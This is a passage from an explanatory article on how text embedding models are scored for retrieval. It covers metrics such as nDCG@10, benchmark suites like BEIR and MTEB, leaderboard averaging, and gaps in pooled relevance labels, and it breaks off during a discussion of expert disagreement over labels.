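# How to benchmark text embedding models fairly

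## What is a text embedding model, and how is its retrieval scored?

A text embedding model is a neural network that turns text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Search engines use these vectors to find passages that answer a query even when the two share few words, and chatbots use them to look things up in a company's own documents. Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, NVIDIA, Cohere and many smaller firms offer such models. People mostly choose among them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of queries and documents for which somebody has recorded which document answers which query. A benchmark score is a single number, and interpreting it requires knowing how the model works and how the score is calculated.

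### From text to search results

Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, describe how Google's current open model produces a vector. The network splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token that also depends on the tokens around it. It then averages these vectors, maps the average to 768 numbers and rescales the result to length 1. A three-word query and a full page both become 768 numbers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, use the final token's vector instead of an average, and the three sizes of their Alibaba model return 1,024, 2,560 or 4,096 numbers. Longer vectors take more space to store and more computation to compare. Users can shorten EmbeddingGemma 2's vectors, but the average score on twelve code-search tasks then drops from 78.7 at full length to 76.2 at 256 numbers and 71.4 at 128.

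Search then has an offline and an online part. Ahead of time, the system embeds every document in the corpus, the collection that users search, and stores the vectors; long documents usually go in as separate passages. When a query arrives, the system embeds it with the same model and returns the *k* documents whose vectors lie closest. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

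$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

For example, the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and score 0. Length doesn't affect the score, so (8, 6) also scores 0.96 against (3, 4). If the model rescales every vector to length 1, the denominator is 1 and the dot product alone gives the same ranking.

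Many models also expect a query instruction, a short text before the input that marks it as a search query or names the task. Schechter Vera and colleagues use different prefixes for queries and documents, while Zhang and colleagues add an instruction only to the query. An evaluator who omits the instruction is testing the model on a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

### Training on matching and non-matching pairs

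Developers train these models on examples of what should and should not match. Each example has a query, a passage that answers it (the positive) and some passages that do not (the negatives), and training adjusts the network so that the query's vector moves towards the positive and away from the negatives. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, give the usual form of this contrastive loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

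$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_{p\in S}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p)/\tau}}$$

Here $p^{+}$ is the positive, $S$ contains the positive and all the negatives, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. When the positive is much more similar to the query than any negative is, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0.

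The most readily available negatives are the positives of the other queries in the same training batch. Most are about unrelated subjects, so the model soon learns to tell them from the positive and then gains little from them. A hard negative is a passage that resembles the query in wording or subject but does not answer it. For a question about the boiling point of ethanol, a passage on the boiling point of methanol is a hard negative, and a football report is an easy one. On MS MARCO, Microsoft's collection of web-search questions, Wischounig and colleagues report a mean reciprocal rank (defined below; 1 is perfect) of 0.261 for training with random in-batch negatives and 0.299 after adding hard negatives from a keyword search. A method called ANCE, which keeps searching for new hard negatives with the partly trained model, reached 0.330.

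A search for hard negatives also turns up some passages that answer the query but lack a label. The developers of RocketQA, a retriever, estimated that 70% of the top-ranked unlabelled passages were such false negatives. Developers therefore filter the candidates. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which covers models that search images of pages, keeps only those whose similarity to the query is below 95% of the positive's. Another model computes these similarities, so the filter is a guess about relevance. What counts as "close in meaning" for an embedding model depends on what its developers paired in training, and two models can differ on it without either being faulty.

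### BM25, the baseline

Keyword search is the obvious thing for an embedding model to beat, and BM25 is the standard version of it. BM25 involves no neural network. It adds up a contribution from each query word that occurs in the document, by a formula that Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25* sets out:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}_t}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,\mathrm{tf}_{td}}{k_1\big((1-b)+b\,L_d/L_{\mathrm{ave}}\big)+\mathrm{tf}_{td}}$$

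The first factor is larger for rarer words. In it, $N$ is the number of documents and $\mathrm{df}_t$ is the number that contain word $t$. The second factor depends on how often the word occurs in the document ($\mathrm{tf}_{td}$) and on the document's length relative to the average ($L_d/L_{\mathrm{ave}}$). Each additional occurrence adds less than the one before. With $k_1=1.2$ and a document of average length, one occurrence gives a factor of 1, ten give 1.96, and the factor never exceeds 2.2. The constant $b$ sets how much the formula penalises long documents.

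This baseline, BM25, also has settings, including $k_1$ and $b$. The Stanford page recommends a $k_1$ between 1.2 and 2 and a $b$ of 0.75 for anyone who cannot tune them. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), which compared ten retrieval methods across 18 datasets, used its software's defaults, a $k_1$ of 0.9 and a $b$ of 0.4. It found that embedding models of the time often did worse than BM25 on kinds of text they had not trained on.

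BM25 misses paraphrases, while an embedding model may give too little weight to an exact name, a product code or a rare technical term. Pereira Barata (2026), in *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?*, tested both on five Dutch datasets and found that adding embedding models to BM25 brought no gain on one of them, Open Tender. A comparison of embedding models that leaves out BM25 cannot show whether the best model improves on it enough to justify using it.

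### Test collections

An evaluator needs a test collection to score any of these methods. The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) describes its three parts: documents, queries that express information needs, and relevance labels, which record judgements of whether a document answers a query. Some collections use graded labels, such as 0 for irrelevant, 1 for partly relevant and 2 for highly relevant.

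This way of scoring retrieval follows the Cranfield collection, which British researchers began in the late 1950s. According to Stanford NLP, it has 1,398 abstracts of aerodynamics articles and 225 queries, with a label for every pair, or about 315,000 judgements. Nobody can label every pair in a modern-sized collection. By 1999, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST has run since 1992, had gathered 1.89 million documents for its main task, and labelling them all would take that many judgements for each query. Later collections have labels for only a small part of the corpus, and scoring usually counts an unjudged document as irrelevant.

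The number of relevant documents per query varies enormously between datasets. Among those that Thakur and colleagues assembled, MS MARCO averages 1.1 per query in a corpus of 8.8 million passages, while TREC-COVID, a collection of pandemic research papers, averages 493.5. The same score therefore means different things on the two datasets.

Laboratory tests are cheaper than studies with users and better at isolating causes. But Ellen Voorhees of NIST, who has long organised such tests, calls them "necessarily an abstraction" in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, one in which relevance means only similarity of topic.

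### Three ways to score a ranking

Recall@k is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the first *k* results:

$$\mathrm{Recall@}k=\frac{\text{relevant documents in the first }k\text{ results}}{\text{all relevant documents for the query}}$$

Sanchez and Dehnad (2026), in *The Commercial Tax*, illustrate Recall@k with a question about the famous bridge in the birth city of the composer of *Scanderbeg*. The composer is Vivaldi, the city is Venice, and the bridge is the Rialto. The answer needs three passages, so a model that places two of them in its first five results has a Recall@5 of 2/3, or 66.7%. The order of the first *k* results doesn't affect the score. When a query has more than *k* relevant documents, even a perfect ranking scores below 1. TREC-COVID queries have an average of 493.5 relevant documents, and with that many, a perfect ranking gets a Recall@10 of about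 0.02.

Reciprocal rank looks only at the first relevant document. If that document stands at rank $r$, the score is

$$\mathrm{RR}=\frac{1}{r},$$

so 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth, and 0 if no relevant document turns up. The mean over all queries is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. It suits queries with one right answer. Pereira Barata used it alone, because every query in the five Dutch datasets has exactly one relevant document.

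The score that most retrieval benchmarks report is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each result contributes its relevance label, discounted by its position, and the total is then divided by the best total that any ranking could have reached. *RankSHAP* (2024) gives the formula and credits it to Järvelin and Kekäläinen, who introduced it in 2002:

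$$\mathrm{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\mathrm{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG@10}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@10}}{\mathrm{IDCG@10}}$$

where $\mathrm{rel}_i$ is the label of the document at rank $i$ and IDCG is the DCG of the ideal order.

If a query has two relevant documents with yes-or-no labels, and a model ranks them 1 and 4, the first contributes $1/\log_2 2 = 1$ and the second $1/\log_2 5 = 0.431$, so the DCG is 1.431. The ideal order puts them at ranks 1 and 2, which gives $1 + 1/\log_2 3 = 1.631$. The nDCG@10 is therefore 1.431/1.631 = 0.877. Recall@10 and reciprocal rank are both 1 here; only nDCG is lower because the second document came late. If that document were at rank 10, the nDCG@10 would be 0.790, and if it were outside the top ten, 0.613. Benchmark tables report the average over all queries, often multiplied by 100, so 0.877 appears as 87.7.

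Thakur and colleagues chose nDCG@10 for *BEIR* because they wanted one score for every dataset. Recall ignores order, and reciprocal rank cannot use graded labels. nDCG has two versions, which differ when labels are graded. One uses the label itself as the gain and the other uses $2^{\mathrm{rel}}-1$, so a document of grade 3 is worth 3 in the first and 7 in the second. The two agree for yes-or-no labels. Software also varies. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares libraries that compute nDCG for recommendation systems, and seven of them treat every positive grade as 1. An eighth returned 0.463 where the others gave 0.093, because its code did not divide by the ideal score.

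Recall@10 and nDCG@10 can also put two models in opposite order. Suppose again that a query has two relevant documents:

| | Ranks of the relevant documents | Recall@10 | Reciprocal rank | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1; the other not in the first ten | 0.5 | 1 | 0.613 |
| Model B | 8 and 10 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.371 |

Model A is better for someone who reads only the top result. If a language model receives all ten passages and needs both facts to write its answer, model B is better because model A retrieves only one of them. This is why Sanchez and Dehnad use recall for questions that chain several facts together.

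The choice of cut-off can also change which model ranks higher. On their 1,000 questions, Cohere's Embed v4 leads OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large at Recall@5, by 60.21 to 59.48, but trails it at Recall@10, by 69.08 to 70.15. They did not test that pair directly, and gaps of about a point may well be noise with this many questions, but a vendor who chose the cut-off could have advertised either result.

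### The model and the system around it

Qwen3 Embedding is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it. Its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use, whereas the terms of NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2, another open-weight model, forbid it. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large is proprietary. OpenAI does not release the parameters, so customers send text to its API, the company's online interface, and get vectors back. Open-weight and proprietary models are scored the same way, but an evaluator cannot keep a fixed copy of a proprietary model, and its owner can change it without changing its name.

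A score for either kind measures the model alone only if the rest of the search system doesn't affect the result. Sanchez and Dehnad ensured this by comparing every query with all 11,656 passages in their corpus. Large deployments mostly use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which is faster but misses some of the closest vectors. In the final score, those misses would be indistinguishable from a weakness in the model. Sanchez and Dehnad's figures are therefore upper limits that a working system may not reach.

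Other components can raise the score. A system may merge the vector results with BM25's, or add a reranker, a second model that reorders the first results. On the 1,000 questions that Sanchez and Dehnad used, NV-Embed-v2 alone finds about 70% of the needed passages in its first five results, while published systems that add other components to an embedding model report 74.7% to 81.7%. In one of these systems, SAG, replacing the open model BGE-Large with NV-Embed-v2 raised the figure only from 80.0% to 81.7%. On their own, the three open models with Apache or MIT licences in Sanchez and Dehnad's test scored 9.7 to 14.6 points below NV-Embed-v2. BGE-Large was not among those three, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a good system can compensate for a mediocre embedding model.

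A model's own score also doesn't measure how much it adds to a system that already has other parts. Pereira Barata used a selection procedure to weight BM25, a small Qwen3 model and two embedding models that ignore context and need much less compute. The procedure chose the weights on nine tenths of the queries and tested them on the rest. Mixing raised MRR on four of the five datasets, by 0.004 to 0.061. The procedure gave the two models that ignore context a weight of zero in all 50 rounds.

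*Evaluation in information retrieval* points out that user satisfaction depends heavily on the layout, clarity and speed of the interface, which Recall@k and nDCG@10 don't measure.

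## What do the standard benchmark suites contain, and how do they rank models?

A model's score on one dataset is a poor predictor of its score on another, so developers usually report an average over a benchmark suite, a fixed set of datasets with common metrics and code. The best-known suites build on one another. BEIR (2021) brought together datasets for search, MTEB (2022) added other uses of embeddings, and MMTEB (2025) added languages and reduced the computation needed to run the tests.

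### From BEIR to MMTEB

Before BEIR, researchers mostly trained a retrieval model on a large dataset such as MS MARCO and tested it on other queries from the same dataset. Embedding models easily beat BM25 on such tests. Thakur and colleagues built BEIR to test models on unfamiliar text, because many organisations have no training data of their own. Its 18 datasets are all in English and cover nine tasks, including question answering, fact checking, citation prediction and the retrieval of news, tweets and biomedical papers. The smallest corpus has about 3,600 documents and the largest about 15 million. BEIR uses nDCG@10 to score models on every dataset.

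TAS-B, an embedding model trained on MS MARCO, did worse against BM25 on unfamiliar text. It scored 0.408 on MS MARCO against BM25's 0.228, but over the 18 other datasets it averaged 2.8% below BM25. On Touché-2020, which tests how well models find arguments, it scored 0.162 against BM25's 0.367.

MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, was designed to test embeddings on many kinds of task. People use embeddings to sort texts into categories, group them by topic and detect paraphrases, but many developers had tested their models only on semantic textual similarity (STS), which compares a model's similarity scores for pairs of sentences with human ratings. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) collected 58 datasets covering eight types of task and ran 33 models on them. The suite covers 112 languages, but only ten of the datasets are multilingual. Its English part has 56 datasets, including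 15 for retrieval. MTEB takes its retrieval data and scoring from BEIR.

Each type of task has its own metric. Retrieval still uses nDCG@10. For classification, the software trains a simple classifier on the model's vectors and reports its accuracy. For clustering, it groups the vectors with a standard algorithm and measures how well the groups match known categories. The STS score is a rank correlation between the cosine similarities and the human ratings.

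MMTEB, the Massive Multilingual Text Embedding Benchmark, is a much larger collection built under the same project by volunteers, many of them native speakers of the languages concerned. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages, where a task is a dataset plus the code that scores models on it. Contributors had to run two multilingual models on each new task, and reviewers checked the task more closely if the scores were near chance, near perfect or about the same for both models.

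To compare models without running all 500 tasks, Enevoldsen and colleagues drew smaller benchmarks from the pool, including a multilingual one with 132 tasks and a new English one, MTEB(eng, v2), with 41. To choose the tasks, they tried to predict each model's score on each task from its scores on the others, dropped the most predictable task, and repeated this until the remaining tasks were harder to predict. They also left MS MARCO and Natural Questions out of the English benchmark because developers often train on them. The old English benchmark could take two days on one GPU for a moderately sized language model. The new one takes about three hours for a model with 7 billion parameters, on a newer GPU.

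| Type of task | English, 2022 | English v2 | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 15 | 10 | 18 |
| Reranking | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Classification | 12 | 8 | 43 |
| Classification with several labels per text | – | – | 5 |
| Clustering | 11 | 8 | 17 |
| Pair classification (such as paraphrase or not) | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Semantic textual similarity | 10 | 9 | 16 |
| Summarisation | 1 | 1 | – |
| Matching translated sentences | – | – | 13 |
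| Retrieval with detailed instructions | – | – | 3 |
| **Total** | **56** | **41** | **132** |

Language coverage is still very uneven. The MMTEB pool has 92 retrieval tasks that include English, 18 that include German and one that includes Urdu. A good multilingual average is therefore weak evidence that a model works well for search in Urdu.

"MTEB" can mean the project, its software or any of its benchmarks, so a score "on MTEB" means little unless the benchmark is named. The label "v2" also refers to two things. The English benchmark v2 is a list of 41 tasks, while the "MTEB v2" that MTEB (2025) announced in October 2025 is a rewrite of the software, with support for images and for search systems that don't use embeddings. The project now offers tasks in more than 1,000 languages and has begun to add audio and video.

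### What an overall average hides

A leaderboard's main score averages over all types of task, but someone who needs a model for search cares only about retrieval, and perhaps reranking. Retrieval makes up 10 of the 41 tasks in the English v2 benchmark and 18 of the 132 in the multilingual one.

The 2022 results contain an almost ideal demonstration. Two families of models, ST5 and GTR, have the same architecture and differ only in the data that their developers used for the final training. That data was sentence pairs suited to similarity tasks for ST5, and MS MARCO's search questions for GTR. Muennighoff and colleagues give these averages for the largest model of each family and for a third model, SGPT-5.8B, which also trained on MS MARCO:

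| | ST5-XXL | GTR-XXL | SGPT-5.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 73.42 | 67.41 | 68.13 |
| Semantic textual similarity | 82.63 | 78.38 | 78.10 |
| Retrieval | 42.24 | 48.48 | 50.25 |
| All 56 English datasets | 59.51 | 58.97 | 58.81 |

ST5-XXL had the highest overall average of all the models tested, but on retrieval it scored 8 points below SGPT-5.8B and about the same as MiniLM-L6, a far smaller model that scored 41.95. Training on pairs of similar sentences doesn't make a model good at finding answers. OpenAI's similarity model of the time is a more extreme example than ST5-XXL, with 78.60 on STS and 18.36 on retrieval.

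The leaderboard reports two averages. Mean (Task) gives every task equal weight, while Mean (Task Type) first averages within each type and then across the types (*Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings*, 2026). In English v2, the ten retrieval tasks together get one seventh of the weight in Mean (Task Type), the same as the single summarisation task, which has 100 samples. Gaining 4 points on every retrieval task would raise a model's Mean (Task) by about 1 point and its Mean (Task Type) by less than 0.6.

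Averaging scores by task type instead of by dataset can change the order of models. On the plain average over the 2022 datasets, SGPT-5.8B beats MPNet by 58.81 to 57.78. Averaging the same results by type puts MPNet ahead, by 57.53 to 57.16. SGPT-5.8B leads by more than 6 points on retrieval, but the two models are nearly level on average across the six types other than summarisation, so the single summarisation dataset determines which model ranks higher.

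The average also combines metrics that measure different things, such as accuracy, rank correlation and nDCG@10, so a score of 0.7 means something different on each. Task types where models' scores vary widely have more influence on the ranking. In the 2022 results, retrieval scores ranged from 7.93 to 50.25, while summarisation scores ranged only from 23.31 to 31.57.

### Mean and Borda count

Enevoldsen and colleagues rank models by Borda count instead, a voting method in which each dataset acts as a voter. With three models, the best on a dataset gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0, whatever the gaps between their scores. The model with the most points over all datasets comes first. For example:

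| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 50 | 63.3 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
| Model C | 40 | 55 | 55 | 50.0 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |

A has the highest mean because of one very high score. B ranks first under Borda because it wins on two of the three datasets. Borda also ties A with C, although A's mean is 13 points higher. The better choice depends on the use. If dataset 1 resembles the documents a company wants to search, A is the right choice regardless of either ranking.

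Borda count and mean score can rank models differently. On the multilingual benchmark, multilingual-mpnet-base ranks sixth of twelve by Borda count with a mean of 52.0, while multilingual-e5-small ranks seventh with a mean of 55.5. The first model was trained on a narrower range of languages, so it probably wins many tasks by a little and loses some by a lot.

Borda count avoids the problem of units because it never adds an accuracy to a correlation. Enevoldsen and colleagues prefer it because earlier work found it more robust for comparing language systems. But it has a weakness that the mean lacks: a model's position relative to another can depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose developers submit four more models to the example above, all scoring between 60 and 90 on dataset 1 and below 50 on the other two. First place on a dataset is now worth 6 points. A gets 6 + 4 + 4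 = 14 and B gets 1 + 6 + 6 = 13, so A overtakes B, although neither has changed. This could happen by accident on a real leaderboard, where one developer often enters several sizes of the same model.

Like a mean, Borda count combines results from different kinds of tasks, so the top-ranked model may not be the best at a particular kind. On the multilingual benchmark, GritLM-7B had the highest retrieval average of the twelve models, 58.3, but multilingual-e5-large-instruct, which averaged 57.1 on retrieval, ranked first by Borda count and by both means.

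### The leaderboard in 2026

*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls MTEB the "de facto reference leaderboard", and developers routinely cite it when they release a model. The leaderboard had over 300 models by early 2025. The project also keeps a legacy leaderboard, so two people can look up "the MTEB leaderboard" and see different tables. The current leaderboard shows averages and a zero-shot score, which is the share of a benchmark's datasets that a model was not trained on.

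Scores have risen quickly. The best of the twelve models Enevoldsen and colleagues tested had a mean of 63.2 on the multilingual benchmark. In February 2026, Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* reported 67.7 on MMTEB and 71.7 on English v2 for a model with 677 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger models do better still. In July 2026, *Bekko Embedding* named Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and pplx-embed-v1-4b as the stronger choices for anyone with the hardware to run them.

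Some claims to first place cover only a restricted group of models, and new submissions can overturn them. Jina AI claims the highest scores among multilingual models with under a billion parameters. In an undated announcement, *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B Model Tops the Multilingual Text Retrieval Leaderboard*, NVIDIA claims first place on MMTEB among "open and portable" models. NVIDIA also calls the table a text retrieval leaderboard, though most tasks in the multilingual benchmark are not retrieval. For a search project, sorting the table by its retrieval column or looking at RTEB, a newer suite that contains only retrieval, makes more sense than starting from the overall rank.

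### Smaller corpora

Embedding the corpus takes most of the time in a retrieval test, so Enevoldsen and colleagues shrank the largest corpora. For each query, they pooled the results of BM25 and two embedding models, multilingual-e5-large and e5-mistral-7b-instruct, and kept the 250 highest-ranked documents. They merged these documents into a new corpus and randomly sampled 1,000 queries from any dataset that had more. This cut HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two Wikipedia passages each, from 5.2 million documents to about 226,000, and the fact-checking dataset FEVER from 5.4 million to about 164,000.

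The high-ranked documents make the test difficult, much as hard negatives do in training. If the documents were sampled at random instead, every model would score close to 1.

Enevoldsen and colleagues tested whether using fewer documents per query changes the ranking of models. They ran seven embedding models on two datasets with 2, 5, 10, 50, 100, 500 or all documents per query, using a single model, e5-large-v2, to select the documents. On Natural Questions, which has about one relevant passage per query, the ranking stayed the same even with two documents per query, although the scores became very high. On TREC-COVID, which has hundreds of relevant documents per query, the ranking became unstable at 100 documents and kept changing as the number fell. This is probably because 100 documents are only a fraction of the relevant ones, so the result depends heavily on which documents are kept.

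They concluded that anything above 100 was safe and chose 250 to be cautious, but they did not test 250. The nearest sizes they tested were 100, where the model ranking on TREC-COVID had already begun to change, and 500. This matters less for English v2, because that benchmark uses TREC-COVID in full. The three datasets it shrinks, HotpotQA, FEVER and Climate-FEVER, average between one and three relevant documents per query, which makes them more like Natural Questions than TREC-COVID.

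Enevoldsen and colleagues also tested the whole English suite, replacing each task with a version that needs less compute. The resulting model ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original. For twelve models, that is about as much disagreement as swapping four pairs of neighbours. This is close enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to determine which model is first and which is second.

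The choice of documents might also favour some models. Suppose a new model tends to rank a certain irrelevant document near the top, and none of the three systems that built the corpus ranked it highly. This mistake would lower the new model's score on the full corpus but not on the shrunken one, because the document has been removed. The three systems benefit much less from such removals, since most of their own highest-ranked documents are still there. So the method may well inflate the scores of models that work differently from the three.

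Shrinking the corpus could also have the opposite effect, because it might remove a relevant document that only the new model can find. This hardly mattered on the two test datasets, because most models ranked the relevant documents high enough for them to stay in. On Natural Questions, the order of the models stayed stable even though one model chose all the documents, which is some reassurance about both effects, though it comes from a single dataset. A score on a shrunken corpus isn't comparable with a score on the full version of the same dataset, and it won't predict how a model does among several million documents.

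### Datasets made for other purposes

Many of the datasets that these suites count as retrieval were originally built for other purposes. Enevoldsen and colleagues describe how they converted them. For question-answering data, they used the questions as queries and the answers as the corpus. For news data, they used each headline as a query and its own article or summary as the relevant document.

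Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks*, criticize BEIR on three grounds. They argue that citation prediction and fact checking differ so much from ordinary search that scores on them offer little insight into it. They also argue that a text written to answer a question tends to share more words with it than a typical document would, so datasets built from such texts overestimate how well models retrieve. Finally, they point to earlier work that found labeling errors in BEIR, introduced when its developers converted the original labels to a common scale. MTEB has many of the same problems because so much of its retrieval data comes from BEIR.

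The ten retrieval tasks in English v2 support much of the first objection. Two test fact checking (FEVER and Climate-FEVER, which share one Wikipedia corpus in their original form), one tests citation prediction (SCIDOCS), and two involve finding duplicates of a forum question. In another, ArguAna, the query is an argument of about 190 words and the relevant document is the best counterargument. It isn't obvious that a model that puts texts with similar meanings close together should be good at this. In the 2021 tests, the reranker that did best on BEIR overall scored slightly below BM25 on ArguAna. The multilingual benchmark goes further, since the MTEB task list includes WinoGrande and SpartQA as retrieval, and both require the model to find the correct answer to a reasoning puzzle.

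Thakur and colleagues had explained their choice four years before this criticism. They wanted to test whether models generalise, so they looked for varied tasks and tried not to give question answering too much weight. They also wanted datasets labelled in different ways, by crowd workers, by experts and through feedback from online communities, so that no single source of bias would affect them all. For MMTEB, Enevoldsen and colleagues report that they filtered datasets for relevance to the type of task and checked that each could distinguish between two models. These checks can catch broken datasets, but they can't establish whether anyone would type such queries into a search box.

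Both sides have a point, because they want different things from a benchmark. An odd task helps show whether a model can handle something new, which is what BEIR was originally meant to test, but it is much weaker evidence about which model will search a company's contracts best. The objection about answers also depends on the use, because a support site that matches customers' questions to written answers is doing exactly what those datasets test. Killingback and Zamani also built their rival benchmark from existing datasets, so they object to how BEIR selected and converted its data rather than to reusing datasets.

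Readers can put together a retrieval score from tasks that resemble their own. The MTEB software can filter published results by task type, language and subject, for instance to all English and French retrieval tasks in law. Since the 2025 rewrite, according to MTEB, it can also save the documents a model retrieved for each query, with their similarity scores. Reading a few dozen of these saved results is a quick way to learn what counts as a correct answer in a dataset.

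## How reliable are the relevance labels and small score differences?

A retrieval score depends on the relevance labels and the sample of queries as well as the model. Missing labels can lower one model's nDCG@10 by more than ten points (a point is 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1) without changing another's. With only 50 queries, two equally good models can differ by several points by chance.

### Pooling and unjudged documents

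Assessors can read only a tiny part of a modern corpus, and organisers usually choose that part by pooling. Several retrieval systems run each query, the organisers merge the systems' highest-ranked documents into a pool, and assessors label the pool. A relevant document that none of the systems ranks highly stays unjudged and counts as irrelevant.

In the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track (DL19), systems searched the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,260 labels for 43 queries, or about 215 passages per query, which is one in 41,000 of the collection. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) reports 37 entries in the passage task, 26 neural and 11 traditional. The labels therefore mostly cover passages that the 2019 systems ranked highly.

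A newer model can lose points for returning a relevant passage that assessors didn't label. Suppose passages X, Y and Z answer a query equally well, but assessors labelled only X and Y because no system in the pool found Z. An old model ranks X first and Y second, and misses Z. A new model ranks Z first, followed by X and Y.

| nDCG@10 | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Z unjudged | 1.000 | 0.693 |
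| Z labelled relevant | 0.765 | 1.000 |

Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, measured this effect for embedding models. They tested five models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's Embed v4, alone and combined with BM25, plus BM25 by itself. A language model labelled the first 100 results from each of these 11 systems. They then took one family of systems at a time and treated the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant, to simulate testing the family after labelling had finished. On TREC-COVID, ten pairs of systems changed order and the largest loss was 5.5 points of nDCG@10. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, eight pairs changed order and the largest loss was 3.3 points. On Natural Questions, no pairs changed order, probably because the systems found much the same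 documents.

### The re-annotation of DL19

The clearest case of missing labels comes from rerankers. *Rank1* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduced rerankers that write out their reasoning before judging a passage's relevance. It compared three sizes of them with three older rerankers, including two RankLLaMA models, on DL19, giving each the same 100 candidate passages per query. The Rank1 models scored far below the RankLLaMA models, and their first ten results contained many more passages without relevance labels.

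Weller and colleagues then labelled every top-ten passage that had no label or that counted as a mistake under the old labels, 295 in all:

| Reranker | Share of top ten judged | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after | Unjudged passages that proved relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankLLaMA-13B | 96.1% | 77.2 | 76.9 | 12 of 17 |
| RankLLaMA-7B | 96.1% | 76.2 | 76.9 | 12 of 17 |
| MonoT5-3B | 91.2% | 72.0 | 74.8 | 19 of 38 |
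| Rank1-7B | 83.5% | 66.1 | 78.6 | 61 of 71 |
| Rank1-32B | 81.9% | 66.0 | 80.1 | 69 of 78 |
| Rank1-14B | 82.3% | 64.8 | 77.6 | 66 of 76 |

The three lowest-scoring models became the three highest-scoring. Rank1-7B gained 12.5 points, while RankLLaMA-7B gained 0.7. RankLLaMA-13B lost a little, presumably because the newly found passages raised the ideal score that nDCG divides by.

The new labels also have weaknesses. Weller and colleagues, who built Rank1, did the labelling themselves. They rechecked only passages where a new label could raise a model's score, so the check could not reveal passages that the old labels wrongly counted as relevant. With only 43 queries, the 3.2-point gap after relabelling is too small to establish that Rank1-32B is better than RankLLaMA. But missing labels clearly caused most of the original gap of about ten points. Meng and colleagues did not relabel anything,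 but they found the same shortage of judgements when the rerankers started from BM25's results. On DL19 and the two tracks that followed it, assessors had judged 76% to 85% of Rank1-7B's first ten results and 96% to 99% of RankLLaMA-7B's.

The lesson also applies to embedding models because evaluators score them with the same labels and formula. An embedding model may have more chances to find unjudged passages because it searches the whole corpus, while these rerankers could only reorder 100 passages that another model had chosen.

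Older collections may be more reliable. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), Ellen Voorhees and two colleagues tested three neural systems, one of them an embedding model, on a TREC collection from 1999. They report that most of the unjudged documents these systems found were not relevant. Weller and colleagues reply that the largest model in that test was BERT, which is small and weak by current standards. *ProSearch* (2026), a collection of laboratory protocols, gives some further reassurance. It compares scores with and without a group of relevant paragraphs that its developers had recovered from near misses. Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score changed by −3.3 to +6.3 points across six subject areas, but by only 1.1 on average, and the order of the models stayed largely the same.

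Whether missing labels matter depends on the collection and on how much the new model differs from the systems in the pool. Anyone with the labels can calculate the share of each model's first ten results that assessors judged. If that share differs widely between two models, their nDCG@10 scores aren't comparable.

### Disagreement and faulty labels

Experts often disagree about whether a document is relevant to a query. In *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts labeled 812 pairs of queries and documents from the court's own regulations as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. The auditors who judged a pair all agreed in 54% of cases. In 18%, at least one chose "irrelevant" and another chose "relevant". One query was "rules of procedure", which could mean the court's own rules, those of its training institute, or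 any of several amendments to both.

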